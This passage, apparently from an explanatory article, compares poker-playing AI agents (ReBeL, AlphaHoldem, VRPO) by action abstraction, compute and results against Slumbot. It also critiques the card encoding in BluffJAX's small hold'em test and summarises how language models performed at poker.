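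This covers about 1,980 of the 19,801 legal first raises, from the minimum to all-in. It is an action abstraction, but a fine and regular one that doesn't rely on poker players' ideas about good bet sizes. The only restriction on the sequence of bets is that the fifth raise in a round must be all-in, which keeps training hands short. Splitting the decision into digits also means that the pull toward uniform play acts on each step, so it favours the mixture of raises produced by choosing digits at random.

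The network reads the events of the hand in order, with separate tokens for a card's rank and suit. It also receives a summary of the current cards, the pot and each player's bet in the current round. The input therefore shows when two cards share a rank or suit, but it includes no measure of hand strength and no card grouping. Fan and Farina used the same network design for all five games in their study, including Dou Dizhu, a Chinese card game for three players. They changed only the encoding of each game and the length and scale of training.

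| | ReBeL | AlphaHoldem | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card grouping | None | None | None |
| Raises it can choose | A few hand-picked fractions of the pot, and all-in | Five fractions of the pot, and all-in | Multiples of 10 chips |
| Looks ahead with the rules | Yes | No | No |
| Graphics cards used | 720 to generate data | 8 for three days | 4 for 63 hours |
| Margin over Slumbot (mbb/h) | 45 ± 5 | 112 ± 16 | 33 ± 19 |
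| Meaning of ± | One standard error | 95% interval | Probably one standard error |

Of the three agents, VRPO relies least on hand-built bet sizes, and ReBeL relies least on assumptions about how cards relate to one another. However, VRPO's critic uses the opponent's cards during training, which a player at a real table cannot see. The margins cannot be used to rank the agents because they come from different years and possibly different versions of Slumbot, and none of the agents played each other.

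### BluffJAX's small hold'em test

In October 2026, Reddi and colleagues published a comparison of search and model-free learning in two-player hold'em as part of their BluffJAX games library. They trained ReBeL and two versions of NFSP on 10 million samples each, with ten seeds. All three then played a frozen ReBeL agent that had trained on 5 million samples. The NFSP agents usually failed to break even. Reddi and colleagues attribute this result to ReBeL's use of the rules.

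The test is far smaller than the others. AlphaHoldem used 6.5 billion samples and VRPO used 1.5 billion. The ReBeL network in this comparison is also much smaller than the original, with two hidden layers of 128 units instead of six of 1,536. It runs two CFR iterations per search, while leading poker programs typically run 100 to 1,000.

The library's input for hold'em also loses information. It marks the player's private cards and the shared cards in a single list of 52 numbers, without recording which are which. A player who holds two aces when the flop is king, seven, two gets the same card input as one who holds a king and a seven when the flop is ace, ace, two. Only the first player has a pair of aces that the opponent cannot see. On the river, the seven visible cards can be split between hand and table in 21 ways, and all 21 give the same card input. The no-limit version adds only two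 numbers about the pot and offers five actions.

This is a lossy state abstraction that nobody chose for strategic reasons. It may have contributed as much to the NFSP agents' poor results as the lack of search did, since ReBeL's search follows the rules and keeps private and shared cards separate.

### Language models at the poker table

Matches between language models, or between a language model and a poker program, test general reasoning and knowledge of poker. They provide little evidence about whether an algorithm can learn a hidden-information game from self-play. An agent like VRPO starts with random weights and learns everything from the hands it plays, whereas a language model has already absorbed written poker strategy and plays without any training on the game. Provost and colleagues tested such models in March 2026, giving each one a text description of the hand and no calculator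 or other tools. OpenAI's models improved from a loss of 1,362 mbb/h for GPT-4 to 160 for GPT-5.3 in under three years, and stronger models have appeared since. GPT-5.3 confused suited and unsuited cards in about 2% of its hands. It also re-raised before the flop only with its best hands, so an observant opponent could tell what it held.
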